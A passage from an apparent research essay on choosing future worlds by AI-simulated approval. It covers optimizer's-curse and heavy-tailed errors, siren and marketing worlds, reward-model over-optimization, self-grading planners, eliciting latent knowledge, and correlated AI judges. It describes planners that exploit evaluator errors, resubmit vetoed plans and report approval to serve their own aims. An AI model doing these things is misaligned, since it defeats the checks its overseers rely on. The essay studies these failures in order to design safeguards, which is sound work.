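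They also compare reflection to walking. People who set off from one spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles, and humanity has hardly begun to reflect. Some of today's agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation, while under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress often relied on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do.

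Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, reflection might lead people to believe them, but they could be so strange that people would have little wish to act on them. If they don't exist, it's hard to see why people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became utilitarians and agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant.

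I think this argument is strong against the claim that most people would converge on a nearly ideal future and be motivated to create it. Approving a city requires much less. Ana and Ruth could disagree completely about what to do with a distant galaxy and still agree that a city without clean water is a bad idea. So limited convergence may be enough to reject many worlds. It is less likely to be enough to approve a strange one, because shared support for health and wealth doesn't help much in judging it.

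### Compromise and division

People who never agree can still make a deal. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Using the invented scores, suppose that the 45% and the 35% fight over whether to build A or C, with equal chances of winning. Each side expects 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 points, so both would rather settle for B, which gives each of them 60. But a side with probability *p* of winning expects 10 + 80*p* points, which is more than 60 when *p* is above 0.625. A group confident of winning has no selfish reason to compromise, so the time to agree on a rule is probably before anyone knows who will control the AI.

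Groups that care about different things have the most to gain from a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a pleasant, recognizably human civilization and another that wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, would find it much harder to agree. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the possibility of such a division to argue that the future could fall between nearly perfect and nearly worthless.

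Dividing resources can also waste opportunities. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of simulations of herself at 1,000 points, and any galaxy devoted to the shared good at 1 point, whoever owns it. Acting alone, she will choose the simulations. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million points instead of 1,000. To do this, they need a way to make binding agreements and enough moral common ground for there to be a good they all value.

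In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a parliament for the case where there are no moral facts. In the post's example, after ideal reflection, 50% of humans would want to maximize total welfare, 30% would hold a person-affecting view (roughly, that what matters is how things go for particular people), and 20% would count an extra life as good only above some level of welfare. AIs would then decide as if these views held seats in those proportions. This preserves minority views that could be lost in an average. However, it requires an accurate forecast of how billions of people would change their minds, and simulators have so far struggled to forecast a three-day discussion. The seat shares also don't determine the voting rule. Under simple majority rule, the largest party would need only one defector from another party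 to win every vote.

Bargaining has its own dangers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are especially worried about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over some of their resources. Those people are worse off if they give in and even worse off if the threat is carried out, so a system that rewards strong preferences could also punish people for having them. A majority could also ban something it slightly dislikes but a minority treasures. And if only a few people hold power when the bargaining starts, most moral views may go unrepresented.

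On a smaller scale, a planner could build A, B and C as three separate cities and let everyone choose. The 45% would get their 90 and the 35% theirs, if their scores were about where they themselves would live. But some people object to how others live. If Ruth thinks it wrong for anyone to grow up with a stranger's memories, moving her to a city that bans the technology doesn't address her objection. Free movement would help adults who regret their choice, but children would start life in whichever city their parents picked, and by the time they were old enough to leave, most would probably want to stay.

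## Choosing among many worlds by simulated approval

A planner could draft thousands of cities, have the simulator predict how reviewers would score each, and build the one with the highest predicted score. This can go wrong even if the simulator is honest and its errors are random, because a city can rank first either by being good or by being overrated by chance.

### Why the winner disappoints

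Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate worlds. Each world's true value is the score reviewers would really give it, and these values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulated score for each world is its true value plus an error, and the errors follow a separate bell curve with the same average and standard deviation.

The reported scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the winning world appears to be worth about

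3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. It multiplies the score by the share of the variance that comes from true value, which is half in this case:

4.6 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2.3.

The other 2.3 is error. The same calculation works for shorter and longer searches.

| Candidates | Winner's reported score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect simulator |
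|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Longer searches still find better worlds, but they also leave the winner's score further from the truth, so the danger is in believing that score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and suggested correcting for it by pulling every estimate towards the average, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

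Suppose the candidates' true scores on Ana's scale average 40 and both standard deviations are 10 points. The highest simulated score among 1,000 cities would then typically be about 86. If the memory-sharing city's 85 was the highest of 1,000 such scores, the best estimate of Ana's real score is 40 + 45/2 = 62.5. The correction would be the same if the city had been the only candidate, but a single candidate would hardly ever score 85.

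This correction changes the winner's estimated value but not which world wins, provided the simulator is equally reliable about every world, which it probably isn't. Suppose half of the 1,000 worlds are familiar and half are strange, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar worlds and 2 for the strange ones. The best-looking strange world will appear to be worth about 6.8 but really be worth 1.4, while the best-looking familiar one will appear to be worth 3.4 and really be worth 2.7. A planner that maximizes the raw score will therefore usually build a strange world when a better familiar one was available. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that if the errors vary most for the worst options, a long enough search can do worse than picking at random.

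### Errors with heavy tails

If errors follow a bell curve, one of more than six standard deviations in a world's favour happens about once in a billion draws, so a very high score has to come partly from the world's true value. With heavy-tailed errors, extreme ones are still rare but much more common than that. The highest scores then nearly always come from a single extreme error, so they are almost no evidence of how good those worlds are.

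For example, suppose one world in 200 has a feature that makes the simulator add between 20 and 2,000 to its score, regardless of its true value. Among 10 candidates, there is a 95% chance that none has the feature, and the winner's true value still averages about 1.0. Among 1,000 candidates, about five will have it, and the one with the largest bonus will win. Its true value averages about 0, so the larger search has eliminated the benefit of searching.

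Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, raising the pass mark eventually brings the average true value of the options that pass back to the overall average. Gui and colleagues consider true values with an upper limit. With bell-curve errors, longer searches get ever closer to the best possible option. If the errors' tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off above average, and if the tails are heavier, it eventually returns to average.

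Designers could easily miss this in testing. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the errors had only slightly heavy tails and quality was still rising at 512 candidates, though the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A search through *N* candidates depends mostly on how accurate the simulator is about the top 1/*N* of scores, so neither a test on 100 worlds nor the average accuracy figures from studies of simulated people would reveal much about a fault that affects one world in a million. Squeezing every score into a range from 0 to 100 wouldn't help, because the worlds would stay in the same order.

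Kwa and colleagues examined two existing reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is encouraging because it suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and nobody has measured the errors of a simulator that predicts opinions of unfamiliar ways of life.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a search that goes wrong less randomly. He imagined an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who decide which one to create. The AI would design a *siren world*, which seems irresistible but contains terrible suffering where the inspectors won't look. A world is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI would have plenty of places to hide the suffering.

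Armstrong then pointed out that the evil AI isn't necessary. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds, so an unrestricted search for the world that looks best could find one by accident. He had in mind proposals like Christiano's 2012 construction, in which a hypothetical person might search through possible worlds.

Armstrong thought the search would tend to find *marketing worlds*, which need not hide anything terrible but rank highest because they are the best at impressing the inspector. He expected this even if worlds that look good because they are good are much more common than worlds that hide so much suffering, which takes elaborate machinery. A world full of puppets could announce all day how happy they are in case someone was watching, and might well score higher than a really good world, where people wouldn't spend their days that way.

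Simulated residents don't solve this problem. Suppose a planner compares a million versions of Ana's city, and a simulated Ana scores each one on the tenth anniversary of her arrival. In some versions, a festival falls that week, and everyone shares their happiest memories of the year. Those versions score higher, even if the other 51 weeks are no better. No one added the festival to influence Ana, but the search selects for it. Designers could have her score the city on random dates instead, but the search would then select for anything else that raised her score without improving her life.

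Armstrong's main suggestion was to choose at random among the worlds people would judge acceptable, instead of looking for the best one. Siren and marketing worlds should be rare in that group because they have to meet such specific criteria. He also considered searching fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would probably include no marketing worlds, but no good ones either, and he guessed that finding good ones might require searching a trillion. As a compromise, he proposed searching only the futures that follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. That gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, futures, most of which would at least resemble something people might choose.

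A reader fairly objected that lowering the standard for simulated approval doesn't make worlds better in ways the simulator fails to measure. Choosing at random among acceptable worlds reduces the risk of getting a world designed to impress, but the result may still be mediocre.

### Over-optimized reward models

Reward models, which predict human ratings in RLHF, are the nearest thing to simulated reviewers that researchers have tested under this sort of pressure. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick the best of *n* answers, and checked how the large model scored the winners. The scores rose at first and then fell, following

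*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *R* is the improvement over an ordinary answer and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance *d* measures how far the selection has moved from ordinary answers, with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the improvement would peak at the best of about 150 answers and disappear at the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000.

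Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in the true score on answers that differ from the training data. Bell-curve errors can't explain it, because with those the true score never goes down. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A simulator would face this problem with almost every proposed world, since the worlds are meant to be unlike anything in its training data.

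Newer results are more mixed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, choosing among up to 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In the worst one, the highest-scoring program was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. So over-optimization seems to be a problem for particular reward models on particular tasks, at least in small searches. Gui and colleagues also found that limiting the number of candidates helped in the bad cases, but working out the limit requires knowing which answers are correct, and designers don't have such answers for cities that nobody has built.

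Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a much larger model playing the human and up to 8,192 answers to choose from. They trained the smaller models on comparisons labelled by the large one, and found that the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it is proportional to that, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. In their theoretical model, searching harder doesn't help once the number of comparisons is the limit. This is discouraging for proposed worlds, because designers can't collect any comparisons from people who have lived in two of them.

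*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that using several reward models together reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The experiments involved systems too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may not hold for systems that can.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that competence is what makes an agent dangerous when it maximizes a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes. Under conditions they specify, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind does much worse than one acting at random, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Simulated approval of a finished world is such a score, so designers have reason to limit how hard a planner can optimize for it.

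### Four ways to use a simulated verdict

One way to limit the pressure is to change what the verdict is used for. The table uses the 1,000 worlds from the first example, with errors that follow a bell curve. The third column shows how much the simulator overestimates the accepted world on average.

| Use of the verdict | Rule | Average overestimate | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to maximize | Build the highest-scoring world | 2.3 | Most protection against siren and marketing worlds |
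| Pass mark | Build a random world from the top 1% | 1.9 | A little quality, with true value falling from 2.3 to 1.9 |
| Veto | Discard the lowest-scoring tenth, then let people choose for other reasons | 0.1 | Nearly all the help in finding good worlds |
| Advice | Show real reviewers the top five and let them decide | 2.0, minus any errors they catch | Speed, and worlds that today's reviewers can't appreciate |

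Using the pass mark sacrifices surprisingly little. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer similarly chooses at random from the top share of a set of options. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it as an alternative to maximizing a score that leaves out some of what people care about. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% can choose any given option at most 100 times as often as random choice would. If one candidate in a million is a siren world, the chance of building one is at most 1 in 10,000. A planner that searched ten million such candidates for the highest score would almost certainly find a siren world and probably build it.

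However, the guarantee applies only if siren worlds are that rare among the candidates. They could be common if the planner writes the candidates itself and gets a reward for each one that passes. Setting a very high pass mark also amounts to maximizing, so heavy-tailed errors can make that useless too.

The simulator's advice is less safe than it looks when the simulator also picks the shortlist. Errors raise the five finalists' scores by an average of 2.0, almost as much as they raise the single winner's. Reviewers may catch some of these errors, perhaps by asking what the city is like outside festival week, but they could miss any that a visit wouldn't reveal. They could avoid this selection effect by choosing a few worlds for their own reasons before consulting the simulator, but then an unfamiliar city like Ana's would probably never make the list.

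### A veto and a maximized score on the same city

Four versions of the memory-sharing city illustrate the difference between a veto and a maximized score. The scores are invented, and the designers can see only the simulated ones.

| Version | Real score | Simulated score | Highest score wins | Pass mark of 50 | Veto below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first proposed | 60 | 85 | Loses | Passes | Survives |
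| Festival in survey week | 40 | 97 | Wins | Passes | Survives |
| Sharing only within families | 70 | 20 | Loses | Fails | Blocked |
| No way to leave | 10 | 30 | Loses | Fails | Survives |

If the highest score wins, the planner builds the festival version, but only because of a 57-point error. That error makes no difference under the veto, since the festival version's real score of 40 would also have kept it in. The 50-point error on the family version doesn't affect the maximizing planner, which would have chosen the festival version anyway, but it causes the veto to block the best of the four. So maximizing is vulnerable mainly to errors that make a world's score too high, while a veto can also lose good worlds to errors that make them look terrible.

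The veto also lets through the version that nobody can leave, which the simulator overrated by 20 points. Real reviewers would probably reject it without any simulation. But if they chose at random among the three remaining options, the average real score would be about 37, slightly worse than the festival city's 40. A veto is therefore useful mainly when people already have a decent way of choosing and want some protection against disasters they might overlook.

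The veto also works only if the planner can't keep resubmitting rejected cities. Suppose the city that nobody can leave has a real score of 10, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10. To avoid the veto, the simulator must overrate the city by at least 15 points, which has about a 7% chance of happening. If the planner can change a few details and resubmit after each rejection, with a new random error each time, the city has a 97% chance of getting through within 50 attempts. Designers would have to limit resubmissions or treat near-copies of a rejected city as the same city.

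## Trusting the evaluated system to run the simulation

A planner that searches for high scores can exploit a simulator's honest mistakes. A different problem arises if the simulator isn't independent of the plan. The system best able to predict life in the memory-sharing city may well be the one that designed it. If designers also use that system to predict Ana's score after ten years there, it is assessing its own proposal, and their reasons for believing the score go round in a circle:

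1. Reviewers can't judge the city, so they defer to the simulated verdict.
2. They should believe the verdict only if the simulator is accurate and honest about the city.
3. The simulator is the planner, so they should believe the verdict only if the planner is accurate and honest about the city.
4. But if they already believed that, they could have taken the planner's word that Ana would like the city, without a simulation.

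Here the designers have chosen which version of Ana to ask, but they can't tell whether the answer they get is hers. This differs from the circularity in choosing an idealization procedure, where they couldn't say which version to ask.

The third step isn't quite right, because a system can predict well and still recommend bad plans. This could happen if its developers trained its predictions to be accurate but its plans to win approval. Similarly, an estate agent may know exactly how damp a house is and still be the wrong person to ask whether to buy it. So designers need to work out exactly what they would be trusting the system to do, and three separate things could be wrong.

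- *Shared ignorance.* The planner and the simulator miss the same thing. Suppose that after about six years residents start confusing their own memories with other people's, and can no longer say what they want. If nothing in the training data suggested this, the planner will include no protection against it, and the simulator will predict a contented Ana.
- *Shared aims.* The simulator predicts the confusion but reports 85 anyway, because its training rewarded getting plans approved or because it has some goal that the city would serve.
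- *No outside check.* The 85 may be accurate and honest, but reviewers have nothing to compare it with. A perfect simulator and a terrible one could both report 85.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. Two simulators with opposite aims may have the same blind spot, and a completely honest simulator may know very little about shared memories.

### What an approval is worth

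Suppose a planner proposes 200 worlds, 100 good and 100 bad. A simulator approves 90% of the good worlds and 20% of the bad ones, so 90 good worlds and 20 bad ones pass. An approved world then has a 90/110, or 82%, chance of being good, compared with 50% before the simulation.

A second approval adds less when the two simulators tend to make the same mistakes. The table assumes that both simulators are equally accurate.

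| Second simulator | Good worlds that pass both | Bad worlds that pass both | Chance that an approved world is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Partly shared errors (correlation of 0.56) | 86 | 13 | 87% |
| A copy of the first | 90 | 20 | 82% |

The copy approves the same 110 worlds again, which adds no evidence. The middle row uses the error correlation that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured among three leading AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. At that correlation, the second approval adds less than half as much evidence as an independent one would.

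The chance that an approved world is good also depends on how common good worlds are. If only one unfamiliar world in ten is good, a single approval raises the chance to 33%, and two independent approvals raise it to 69%.

These figures also assume that the bad worlds are typical. If the planner selects bad worlds that the simulator tends to overrate, more of them will pass. If half of its bad worlds pass, an approved world has a 64% chance of being good. If 90% pass, the same as for good worlds, the chance is back to 50% and the approval is uninformative. The simulator could therefore have an excellent record on other people's proposals and still be useless for judging this planner's.

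Shared aims would also make approvals less informative, though a rejection could still be strong evidence that a world is bad. Suppose a simulator biased towards the plan approves 99% of good worlds and 90% of bad ones. If a world has a 50% chance of being good before the simulation, approval raises that chance to only 52%, while rejection lowers it to 9%.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers could try to make the simulator report what it really predicts, which Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a predictor forecasts footage from a camera in a room where a diamond is guarded. To do this, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including anything that would make the footage misleading. Developers then add a reporter, a second component that uses those representations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

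The developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently themselves. At least two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those questions:

- A *direct translator* looks up where the predictor represents the diamond as being, and puts that into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that as its answer. (It is a kind of reporter, so it isn't the same thing as the simulator that predicts Ana's verdict.)

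An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answer whenever people judge the footage correctly. If people answered every training question correctly, the developers can't tell from the training results which one they have. The two disagree when the footage would fool people, which is when the developers most need an honest answer. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes.

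More cameras would help against simple problems, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that look good on every camera. They would rather have a training method that works even in the worst case.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposed solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that people sent in 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. One idea was to penalize reporters whose answers change suddenly when the situation has hardly changed. If thieves get slightly faster each time, a human simulator will switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" once they are too quick for the camera, while an honest reporter will keep saying "stolen". The center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse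 its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers might change suddenly too. The other main approaches also had counterexamples, and the center awarded the prizes for promising ideas, not for a solution.

Now suppose the question is whether Ana would approve of the city after ten years. Developers could train a reporter on changes with known results, such as whether people liked a new job after a year. A direct translator would report the score the predictor predicts for Ana. A human simulator would report the score today's reviewers would expect from her if they saw the same material. The two would usually agree about a new job. But reviewers might watch ten years of cheerful street scenes from the city and expect a high score, so a human simulator would report 85 even if the predictor's score for Ana was 20. The designers wanted a simulation because they didn't trust their own judgment of the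 city, but this reporter would only reproduce that judgment.

Even a direct translator would report 85 if the city changed Ana until she sincerely gave that score, as in the paperclip advertisement example. The designers would have to ask why she would give that score. Christiano and colleagues think questions about causes are the important ones. If Bob says Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned it at school. If a tiny machine in his brain had produced the answer instead, an honest reporter shouldn't tell them he learned it at school.

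However, they seek answers only to questions that already have a clear meaning for people. "Can residents leave?" is one such question, but "Is this Ana's own opinion?" may not be if half of what she remembers happened to her neighbours. The predictor could forecast every word she says without representing anything that answers the second question.

So a solution would solve much of the problem of shared aims, because reviewers could see unwelcome predictions that the simulator would otherwise leave out. It would not help with shared ignorance, because a reporter can't report information the predictor lacks.

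### How independent AI judges are

Nobody has tested whether a planner's simulator is biased towards that planner's cities. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models that judge written answers, including their own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used checklists that a program could verify, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed its tests. They measured how often each judge passed items that an answer had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, although it was the most accurate judge of code overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its average accuracy therefore did not show how much worse it was at judging its own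 work. The bias was weaker for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges.

This apparent favouritism could come from repeated errors. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again when judging the code. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer in place of its own. On average, the judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

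Most of what looked like shared aims therefore seems to be shared ignorance. That is somewhat reassuring about the models, but it doesn't help Ana much, because a bad plan can pass for either reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that telling the two apart also requires correct answers from an independent source. Nobody has such answers for the city. The layout of a conversation can also affect models' judgments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation.

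Using a different model as the judge reduces self-preference but doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models that made the same mistakes as it did and underrated stronger models that were right where it was wrong. A simulator might therefore reject a good city because the planner was right about something the simulator got wrong.

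More recent models have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

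*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Three leading judges therefore provided about as much independent information as one and a half. Leading models from different companies were roughly as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another. On a set of comparisons about safety, the three judges' average accuracy fell to 71% and their correlation was 0.60. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because three accurate judges will all count as wrong whenever the key is wrong. But the judges did worse on a task that depends more on values without becoming any more independent, which is not encouraging.

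Even unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Judges who were individually as accurate but made errors independently would have been wrong on about 0.01%.

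### Five remedies

The table lists several ways designers could make a simulated verdict more trustworthy and shows how far each one deals with the three forms of circularity.

| Remedy | Shared ignorance | Shared aims | No outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator built by others | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Doesn't help |
| A simulator frozen before the plan exists | Doesn't help | Helps somewhat | Doesn't help |
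| Backtests on predictions that have since resolved | Reveal it on familiar subjects | Help a little | Help on familiar subjects |
| Several simulators, with any alarm heeded | Helps if their errors differ | Helps if one of them has different aims | Doesn't help |
| Real people checking sampled steps | Helps where people understand the step | Helps where people understand the step | Helps where people understand the step |

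A simulator built by another organization is less likely to have a goal that this city would serve. But its developers probably trained it on much of the same text, so it may well miss the same things. Hossain and colleagues reduced this overlap by adding small open models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Small models are often wrong, though, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves.

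Designers could also choose simulators that produce very different text. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much the outputs of 38 models had in common by compressing them in pairs, since similar texts compress better together. The least similar pairs of models had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak across all pairs, but designers can run the test without knowing how a company trained its model.

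Freezing a simulator means fixing it, and giving a copy to somebody else, before the planner starts work, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the finished plan. This resembles the condition in hindsight training that a chatbot's advice must not change what the world model predicts about a product. Freezing doesn't remove any bias the simulator already had, which is a serious limitation if the simulator is an earlier version of the planner. The planner also mustn't be able to consult the simulator freely, or it could search for cities that the simulator overrates. Freezing doesn't correct shared ignorance either, because a frozen simulator learns nothing new.

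Backtests compare a simulator's predictions with past events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. On average, all three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. A similar tendency in a simulator would favour approval, and designers could discover it with a backtest, without building anything.

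The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, but this probably exaggerates how similarly they reason. Two forecasters who answered 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on what happened. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as possibly leaked, meaning the models may have seen the outcomes in training. All three models had answered these questions correctly with extreme confidence, so some were probably just easy. Using questions that resolve after the simulator is frozen would prevent such leaks.

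A good record in backtests doesn't settle whether a simulator can be trusted. If it makes no serious errors in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The tests would also involve things like new jobs and moves abroad, and accuracy on those may be a poor guide to accuracy on shared memories. A simulator that favours the city has no reason to misreport whether somebody liked a new job in 2024, so its honesty about the job is only weak evidence that it would be honest about the city.

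Designers who use several simulators have to decide what to do when the simulators disagree. A majority vote can fail if the simulators make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The votes alone didn't show which model to believe, but designers don't need to know that if a single rejection pauses a plan until people have looked into it. This rule also helps against shared aims, because one simulator with different aims can pause the plan, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to have different aims.

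Requiring every simulator to approve a world produces many false alarms. Suppose that half of the proposed worlds are good, and that designers use five simulators, each of which approves 90% of good worlds and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all five will approve 59% of good worlds and only 0.03% of bad ones, so a world that passes is almost certainly good. But if all five wrongly approve one bad world in ten, a world that passes has about an 86% chance of being good, compared with 82% for a single simulator, and 41% of good worlds still set off an alarm. Alarms are much easier to deal with if they come with a reason that people can check, like the simulated resident's complaint about not being able to take back a memory.

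Having real people check sampled steps is the only one of these remedies that brings in new human judgment about the city itself. The simulator would have to record what happens to Ana in each of the roughly 520 weeks in ten years before anyone chose which weeks to check. People who know her could then look at 50 weeks, chosen at random, and say whether she would behave that way. If ten of the 520 weeks are badly wrong, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If the final score depends on a single bad week, their chance of seeing it is only about 10%, so they should also look at the weeks when her opinion changed most.

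Ana is shy, so her friends would notice if the simulation had her hosting a party every night, but they would struggle to say whether a week of recalling a neighbour's divorce would make her kinder or more withdrawn. People can check the familiar parts of the simulation but need it mainly for the unfamiliar ones, which is the same gap as in training a reporter.

### The objection that all trust is circular

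One could object that these standards are unfair because nothing could meet them completely. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, but he thought that we have to trust our faculties anyway. People also have to trust their future selves to some extent, as Christiano and colleagues point out in defence of their chain of delegates. If some unproved trust is unavoidable, it may seem arbitrary to refuse it to the simulator.

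But people have plenty of other evidence that their eyesight is reliable. They reach for a cup and feel it in their hand, and other people describe the same street in the same way. These checks sometimes reveal errors, which is how people learned that a straight stick looks bent in water. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who, by contrast, trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. Each time she looks at it, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and so that the gauge is right again. She could do this a hundred times without learning whether the gauge is accurate, because nothing she does could reveal a fault. Designers would make the same mistake if they treated a planner's own simulation of Ana as confirmation of its plan.

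Designers can get some evidence of the simulator's accuracy that doesn't depend on the planner by testing its predictions on emigrants, new parents and volunteers in a diary-sharing experiment. If it passed, they would have decent reasons to believe its predictions about loneliness, friendships or how many people would leave the city, but much weaker reasons to believe its account of living with other people's memories.

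How much trust is reasonable without proof also depends on what alternatives people have. People can't stop using their senses while they wait for proof that the senses are reliable. But Ana and her neighbours can leave the city unbuilt, or start with a few hundred volunteers who share one memory at a time.
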